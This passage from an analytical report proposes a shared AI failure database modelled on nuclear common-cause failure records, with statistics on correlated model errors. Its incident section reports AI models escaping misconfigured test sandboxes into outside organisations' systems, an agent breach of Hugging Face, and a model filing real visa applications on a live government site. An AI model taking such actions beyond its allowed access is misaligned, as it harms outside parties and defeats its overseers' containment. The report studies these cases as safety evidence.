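Still, part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who both give every event a 50% chance will have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome gives them both the same error. This also affects people, but the human figures come from other research, so the gap between people and models is only approximate. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

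Not every study finds a high correlation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models deviated from the desired response on each of 62 tasks. Most of the weaker models formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.90. The correlation between the two best, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12. This runs counter to the finding that more accurate models share more errors.

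With 62 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, so a moderate correlation is possible, but not one near the 0.74 that Claude and Gemini had in forecasting. The studies used different versions of the models and measured different things. A correlation between two models seems to apply only to the kind of task it was measured on, so a buyer who wants a second model as a check should measure the correlation on the kind of task being checked.

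Shared errors matter most where one model checks another, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve the wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines this use. In one set of its trials, Google's Gemma 2 27B judged dozens of other models on about 8,700 questions each. The finding about developers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests choosing a checker from a different company, but the programs written by coding agents show that this may not be enough.

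Algorithmic monoculture is wide reliance on one algorithm, or on several that behave alike. It can do harm even when the systems aren't meant to back each other up. Suppose ten employers each screen applicants with a model that wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ones. If the models' errors are independent, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten employers. If all ten use the same model and apply the same criteria, a fifth of good applicants are rejected everywhere. If the models differ but their errors correlate, the share rejected everywhere is somewhere in between, and it gets closer to a fifth as the correlation increases.

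### From benchmarks to failures in use

Benchmark designers choose their questions, often because they are hard, and users ask a model other things. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that engineers cannot infer it from tests in a different one. The same is true of shared failures, because the mean of d² depends on which inputs come up.

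Suppose two models each fail on half of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Hard inputs make up 50% of a benchmark but only 0.1% of ordinary use:

| | Benchmark | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 25% | 0.05% |
| Both fail | 12.5% | 0.025% |
| Compared with independence | 2 times higher | 1,000 times higher |
| Correlation between failures | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the second fails if the first has | 50% | 50% |

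The benchmark greatly overstates how often both models fail and greatly understates the error in assuming they fail independently. Only the last row is the same in both settings, and only because the hard inputs are equally hard in both. So a conditional probability is probably the most useful figure to take from a benchmark, but it needs checking against failures in use.

Two models in use also rarely receive exactly the same input. They may have different instructions, documents and software tools, which could make them less likely to fail together, as loose linking did for Tandem's machines. But they may depend on the same cloud service or contractor, which question-and-answer tests don't measure.

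Failure rates are also harder to measure in use than on a benchmark, where the designers know how many questions each model answered. A public incident report usually describes what went wrong but not how many similar uses went well.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Shared failures can be hard to classify outside a benchmark, as a group of incidents from the summer of 2026 shows. Several AI developers disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests that should have kept the models isolated.

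According to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Anthropic's models reached three organisations and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached one third-party service. OpenAI also reported an incident. All three companies were working with Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that assesses AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. Google's case became public last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified all four companies in late July.

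Anthropic and Meta both blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment, which gave the models internet access. Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*. Irregular has since said that the breaches at all four companies were one issue.

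These statements come from interested parties. A developer may prefer to blame a contractor, and a contractor may prefer one closed issue to four separate ones. But Irregular accepts that the problem lay in its own test environment, which makes its statement more credible. The evidence for a shared cause is therefore fairly good, and it is strongest for Anthropic and Meta.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a repository for AI models, does not belong in this group. Like the others, it happened during testing and involved an outside organisation, but Engadget describes it as "a different matter altogether". Someone sorting incidents by outcome would probably group it with the others and get its cause wrong.

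Whether the four cases meet ICDE's definition of a CCF depends first on what counts as the component. They do not meet it if the component is the AI model, because the misconfiguration gave the models access they should not have had but did not break them. The models also did not form an observed population, since Anthropic's model was not a backup for Meta's.

The isolation around each test is a better candidate for a common-cause failure, since it was meant to contain the model. If Irregular built a separate environment for each developer from the same faulty setup, then several similar barriers failed directly from one cause, as in the grease example, where the cause was a maintenance procedure. The barriers must also have been faulty at the same time or within a short period, which depends on when the tests ran, not on when each company disclosed its case. But if all the tests ran in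 one shared environment, only one component failed, and the event is an explicit dependence like the voltage regulator's shared converter.

Even with separate environments, the four cases would not form a single ICDE event, because each developer's tests are more like a separate plant. Each would need its own record and would qualify only if at least two of its barriers had failed. The incidents are a good example of a shared cause, but the public evidence does not establish that they meet ICDE's definition.

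The misconfiguration also explains only part of what happened. It opened the connection, but an AI model could still have stayed within the limits of its test. The model's own behaviour was therefore a second barrier, and it failed in models from four developers. This looks like Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which separately built systems are given the same hard input.

To show how hard the input was, the incident reports would need to include the number of tests in which each developer's model had the open connection. If it was only a handful, failures at all four companies would suggest that most current models behave this way when they have such a connection. If the models had the connection in thousands of tests and stayed within their limits in nearly all of them, the same four cases would be compatible with a low failure probability.

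## What a shared database of AI failures could take from ICDE and COMPSIS

No published proposal for recording AI failures appears to cite ICDE or COMPSIS. Advocates of such records usually point to other industries. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) covers a non-profit's call for a national AI incident database, with the American systems for aviation incidents and medical-device failures as precedents. Workshop slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) also cite aviation, where staff can report without being identified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, says nuclear energy offers useful lessons but names no nuclear database. The design that follows is therefore new analysis, and nobody has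 tried it.

The paper *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a beta-factor model, a simple method for estimating CCFs, to three AI agents that do the same task and vote on the answer. As in the earlier example of two trains, a fixed fraction of each agent's failures has a cause that makes all three fail. If each agent fails on 1 task in 100 and a tenth of those failures are shared, the group fails on about 1 task in 800, compared with 1 in 3,400 if the agents failed independently.

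The figure of one tenth is invented. The paper points out that agents with different base models (the general-purpose models that companies build products on) typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data, so nobody can assume that the fraction is zero. Pooling records of failures in use would be one way to measure it.

### Which deployments belong together

The AI equivalent of a pump or a diesel generator could be a deployment, meaning a base model plus the instructions, tools and filters a company adds for one job. An observed population would then be all the deployments that use the same base model for the same job, such as checking invoices.

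This stretches ICDE's definition, which covers one system in one plant. Deployments at different companies don't back each other up, so the closest parallel is ICDE's study of failures that affect several reactors. Failures shared across companies still matter, because one cause can do damage in many places at once, and because a company looking for a backup needs to know whether it would fail along with the first product. If a company runs several agents as backups for each other, they form a population in ICDE's strict sense. The database should label such groups separately.

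According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the tool or vendor name is the least reliable way to match an incident to a system. This is a reason not to group deployments by model alone. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while two products with different models may carry the same risk because they do the same job. Requiring the same job as well as the same model would separate the unrelated uses, but it would still miss risks shared by products with different models.

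The database could deal with the second by recording exposure separately for each deployment, along with its model, cloud host and other shared features. If a host caused failures in products with different base models, an analyst could add up the exposure of every deployment on that host. ICDE has no such exposure data for its cross-component failures.

The database should also record the state of every deployment in the group, since data on pairs can understate how often the whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models in one comparison failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A simulation that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%.

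Members would have to register their deployments before anything failed, to avoid leaving out the systems that worked, as ICDE's digital record probably does.

### How to measure exposure

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice form failed to load. To calculate a failure rate, an analyst would need to know how many times a practice form had failed to load. Twenty applications would suggest that the model usually does this if there were 25 such cases, but that it rarely does if there were 100,000.

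Requests are a good unit for a model that answers single questions, and hours of operation are a good unit for an agent that works on its own for a long time. Neither works well for a fault that arrives with an update, because the update reaches the whole group at once, so even a million requests after it count as only one trial of whether the update was faulty.

The population record should therefore also include the number of updates. If a developer has made 40 updates and none has caused a shared failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next update will cause one is about 7%. That limit is high even for a product with millions of successful requests, because those requests provide little evidence about the next update.

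As in ICDE, members would also have to count independent failures, using the same criteria as for shared ones.

### Causes and coupling factors

ICDE's separation of the root cause from the coupling factor would be useful for AI. In the incidents that involved Irregular, the root cause was a misconfigured test environment, and the coupling factor was that several developers had hired the same evaluator. This table suggests how other shared features could fit ICDE's categories:

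| Shared feature | Nearest ICDE coupling factor | How one fault could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Design | An update changes how every deployment behaves |
| Training data | Manufacture | Different models learn the same error |
| Evaluator | Staff and procedures | One faulty test misses the same weakness in several models |
| Safety filter | Design | One filter lets the same harmful request through everywhere |
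| Prompt template | Written procedure | Several agents follow the same bad instruction |
| Cloud host | System layout | An outage stops every deployment on the host |

The cloud host is an explicit dependence rather than a CCF, so the database should record its outages under a separate code.

Companies will often be unsure of the cause of an AI failure. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, note that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. A company that buys access to a model is partly an outsider too, since it probably can't see the training data. The COMPSIS format would suit AI better than ICDE's because it allows for multiple causes and confidence levels.

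### Milder failures and completeness

ICDE's four conditions (complete, degraded, incipient and working) could apply to AI if members agreed on thresholds first. For example, they could call an agent degraded if its error rate had at least doubled but it still did most of its work correctly. Without thresholds, one company would report a small drop in quality that another considered normal.

Most of ICDE's records are of milder events, and an AI database that left such events out would probably lose most of its evidence too. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting, an approach compatible with a pool like ICDE.

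Existing public databases can't show whether a lack of reports means a lack of failures. The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit an event even if they doubt it qualifies. This is a sensible way to find unusual cases, but a model with no entries may just not have attracted attention. In May 2024 the database held 657 incidents and offered no incentive to report, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

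A completeness statement would fix part of this problem. In it, the company would state the job, the period and the method it used to look for failures. The method matters because AI systems can fail without triggering an alert. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that searched only its monitoring records could miss more than a third of its failures and still sign the statement in good faith.

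### Access and the Operating Agent

An AI failure database could adopt ICDE's access rule with little change. A small company that submitted complete records for its one invoice agent would see everyone else's records for invoice agents over the same period. A developer that supplies a base model but runs no invoice agents could instead contribute the date and content of each update to the model.

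The Operating Agent should have no stake in any of the models. It also shouldn't be a company that evaluates them, since an evaluator may be the shared cause of failures in several models. The Forum could provide the legal framework, but its members are the developers whose failures would be recorded, so a separate contractor should check the submissions.

The members would be harder to choose. Most ICDE members are regulators, which don't compete with each other. National AI institutes could be the members of an AI database, and some have much more money than ICDE needs for its central operations. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* gives annual budgets of nearly $90 million for the British institute and $15 million for the American one. But an institute without legal powers would depend on companies to give it their records.

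The database would keep its records closed and publish its findings, as ICDE does. AI adds another reason to do this, because a detailed record of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards may help other people do the same, while a one-sentence description of the mechanism usually would not.

### One invented event

Eight companies use the same base model in agents that compare suppliers' invoices with purchase orders. On 4 May the developer releases an update that makes the model faster. The updated model tends to skip the lookup in the order system and approve invoices from their text alone.

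Five companies receive the update automatically. The agents at companies A and B now skip every lookup. Company C's agent skips 20% of them and company D's skips 10%. Company E's instructions repeat the order to do the lookup, and its agent still does it every time. But according to its logs, the agent now often starts to approve an invoice before finishing the check. The other three companies have locked their agents to the older version of the model.

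On 11 May a supplier tells company A that A has paid it twice. A routine audit finds the same fault at company B on 15 May. The developer warns its customers the next day, and companies C, D and E find the problem in their logs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed population | 8 invoice-checking deployments on one base model |
| Exposed population | 5 deployments that received the update |
| Failure mode | Approves an invoice without the required check |
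| Impairment, A to E | Complete, complete, degraded, degraded, incipient |
| Detection, A to E | Supplier's complaint, routine audit, then log searches at C, D and E |
| Time undetected, A to E | 7, 11, 12, 12 and 12 days |
| Shared-cause factor | High |
| Time factor | High |
| Root cause | Design of the update |
| Contributing cause | No test by the customers before they accepted the update |
| Coupling factor | Base model |
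| Corrective action | Developer restores the old version, and customers test future updates |

This is a partial CCF by ICDE's definitions. The time factor is high because all five impairments began with the update, even though A and B found their faults on different dates.

The Operating Agent would have to recognise that the companies' five reports describe one event. If the pool also holds 45 independent failures, counting the update as one event makes shared failures 1 in 46, or 2.2%. If the reports stay separate, the pool contains 50 single failures and no shared ones. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, since existing definitions don't settle whether the same failure in many deployments is one incident or many.

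AI records could improve on ICDE by replacing its usual weights with measured failure rates, which nuclear analysts rarely have. With the usual weights (here 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1), the impact vector gives a 30% chance that four or five of the agents would fail on the next invoice each receives. But the analyst can see from the logs how often each agent actually skips the lookup, and can use 1, 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 instead, which lowers the chance to 2%.

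The developer and its customers could still disagree about the root cause. The developer might argue that the customers should have tested the update, and the customers that the developer should have found the fault first. Recording both causes is fairer than choosing one. The record should also include the three companies that kept the older version, because they are evidence that delaying an update can protect a deployment.

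### What existing schemes collect

Five existing schemes come closest to this design, though they have different purposes. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take most of their cases from news articles, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The OECD also has a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which other organisations can adopt. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help develop biological weapons.

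The other two schemes are based on law. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and its Code of Practice sets out what developers of general-purpose models should include in their reports. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition of that term.

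In this table, a dash means that neither Sidhu and colleagues nor the Forum's own descriptions mention such a field.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD framework | Frontier Model Forum | EU rules | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a record | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm of a listed kind | A vulnerability, threat or capability of concern | Serious harm | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm |
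| Milder failures | Near harms | – | Some, voluntarily | – | Only certain deception by a model |
| System involved | Often | Use, autonomy and links to other systems | – | Product and software version | – |
| Cause | Outsiders infer it | Set categories and free text | – | Likely cause, then root cause | – |
| Other failures with the same cause | "Variants" | – | – | – | – |
| Exposure | – | – | – | – | – |
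| Completeness statement | – | – | – | – | – |
| Who receives the record | The public | Whoever adopts the framework | Member companies | Authorities | State emergency office |

The EU column combines two sources. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European Commission's report template, which has fields for serial numbers and firmware that seem to suit products better than base models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes the third draft of the Code, which also promised a root-cause analysis. That draft committed developers to reconstructing the chain of events as far as possible.

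The AI Incident Database comes closest to linking failures that share a cause. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the database classes an event as a variant of an earlier incident if the two have similar causes, harms and system characteristics. But similar causes are not necessarily one shared cause, because two companies can make the same mistake independently.

None of the five schemes is certain to record the invoice event. It involves no injury, catastrophe or deception, so it falls outside SB 53. It would count under the EU Act only if the double payments amounted to serious harm to property. It could qualify under the OECD's definition, which also covers harm to property but doesn't require the harm to be serious. The developer could report it to the Forum as a weakness in its model, though the Forum's examples mostly concern attacks on safeguards. The AI Incident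 Database could include it only if someone made the failure public.

Even severe events can fall below a legal threshold for reporting. California officials said that state law did not require a report on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Objections to pooling

A company may refuse to reveal how much customers use its product, since competitors and investors could learn a lot from the figure. The database doesn't need an exact number, so members could choose from broad bands, such as 1 to 10 million requests. An analyst who used 3.2 million for that band would be wrong by a factor of 3.2 at most. If the group has had only two shared failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 30 times the lower end, so exact usage figures would improve the estimate very little.

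Competition law is a related difficulty, because lawyers have reason to worry if rivals exchange monthly usage figures, whatever the purpose. The Forum's agreement shows one way to reduce the risk: it limits members to nine uses of what they receive, all for safety or security. A pool could go further and have members send usage figures only to the Operating Agent, which would return group totals. In a group of two companies, either could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's, so the agent should withhold totals for very small groups. This design would probably reduce the legal risk, but lawyers in each country would have to confirm that.

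Anonymity would be weak because so few developers make leading models. If a report described an update that disrupted invoice agents in May, many readers could guess whose it was. An AI pool could rely on confidentiality terms among its members, as ICDE does. For public reports, it could combine several events or delay publication until the developer had withdrawn the faulty version. Neither method would hide a failure that customers had already noticed, but in that case the report would reveal little new.

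The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. An AI developer could replace its model several times in the years that ICDE takes to publish its first results on a component. Faster publication wouldn't increase the number of failures recorded for each model, which may be too small to estimate a rate. Suppose ten groups of deployments use one model, each group has a shared failure once in ten years on average, and the developer replaces the model after nine months. The expected number of shared failures in those nine months is 0.75.

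Analysts would therefore have to pool events across successive models and estimate a longer-lasting quantity, such as the proportion of updates that cause a shared failure. This works only if developers keep releasing and testing updates in much the same way. Members would also need a fast channel for warnings, separate from the statistical work. In the invoice example, such a channel could have alerted the other companies on 11 May, when A found its fault, rather than 16 May.

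A voluntary pool might also lack the largest operators, as COMPSIS lacked France, Japan and Canada. The Frontier Model Forum has piloted its exchange among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That list includes no Chinese company, and it omits xAI and Nvidia, which both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The Forum plans to extend the exchange to other leading developers, starting with a pilot, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

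Open models, which anyone can download and run, leave a larger gap. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these models and the agents built on them urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that locally run models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open model can't count how often people use it. Companies that run one can count their own requests and join the pool as operators, but criminals won't join.

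If the companies that contribute to the database report fully, its failure rates can still be accurate for them, but those rates would not apply to other companies, which may be more careless.

Finally, the public couldn't scrutinize closed records. This objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear power, because regulators submit most of ICDE's data, whereas AI companies would be reporting on themselves. The public already has little information about AI incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators. It also notes that the EU's rules require no independent investigation. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, the White House Accord doesn't oblige companies to publish their audit results.

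The pool should be separate from the duty to report serious incidents. A nuclear operator must notify its regulator of a serious failure whether or not the failure also enters ICDE. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. Membership in the pool should therefore create no new reporting duties, but this concern doesn't justify excusing members from existing ones. Members should also allow the confidential outside check suggested earlier for ICDE, which an AI pool would need even more.

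### ICDE's conditions for success

Chatri and colleagues list four requirements for a specialised data exchange, the first of which is a critical mass of members. In AI, the number of companies may matter less than the number of deployments, because one developer can supply thousands of customers. Six developers could therefore be enough to start, provided many of their customers also took part. But if all the customers used the same model, the database would cover plenty of usage but contain no information about failures that cross from one model to another.

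The second condition is data more detailed than public reports. AI companies can meet it more easily than nuclear plants in some ways, since software can log every request and the version of the model that handled it. But logs can contain private information, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that people can sometimes recover it from anonymised records. For the invoice event, the pool would need the rate of skipped lookups rather than the invoices. Companies could do much of the analysis themselves and submit only the results, as ICDE's members do.

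The third condition is legal protection, which so far exists only for a narrow exchange of information. The Forum's agreement protects intellectual property and limits how members use each other's information, but it covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, not failure rates. A pool would need further terms, including a rule like CODAP's that keeps records in the database after the member that supplied them leaves. Without that rule, a developer could leave after a bad year and remove its failure records.

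AI is furthest from meeting the fourth condition, a long commitment. COMPSIS closed before it had enough events for statistics. The Forum's agreement dates only from March 2025. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed better incident reporting in a text the French presidency announced in November 2026, but the announcement gave no timetable or penalties. In the United States, a White House task force is designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. That process could outlast a voluntary pledge, but reports to a government don't automatically reach other companies.

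Members could limit their initial commitment by starting with one job and one kind of shared cause, such as invoice checking and model updates. ICDE also runs a trial collection before approving guidelines for a new component. The AI trial should begin with the population records, because all five existing schemes lack exposure data. If companies wouldn't supply usage figures even in broad bands, members would find out within months, before they had spent years, as COMPSIS did, collecting events without the figures needed to calculate failure rates.
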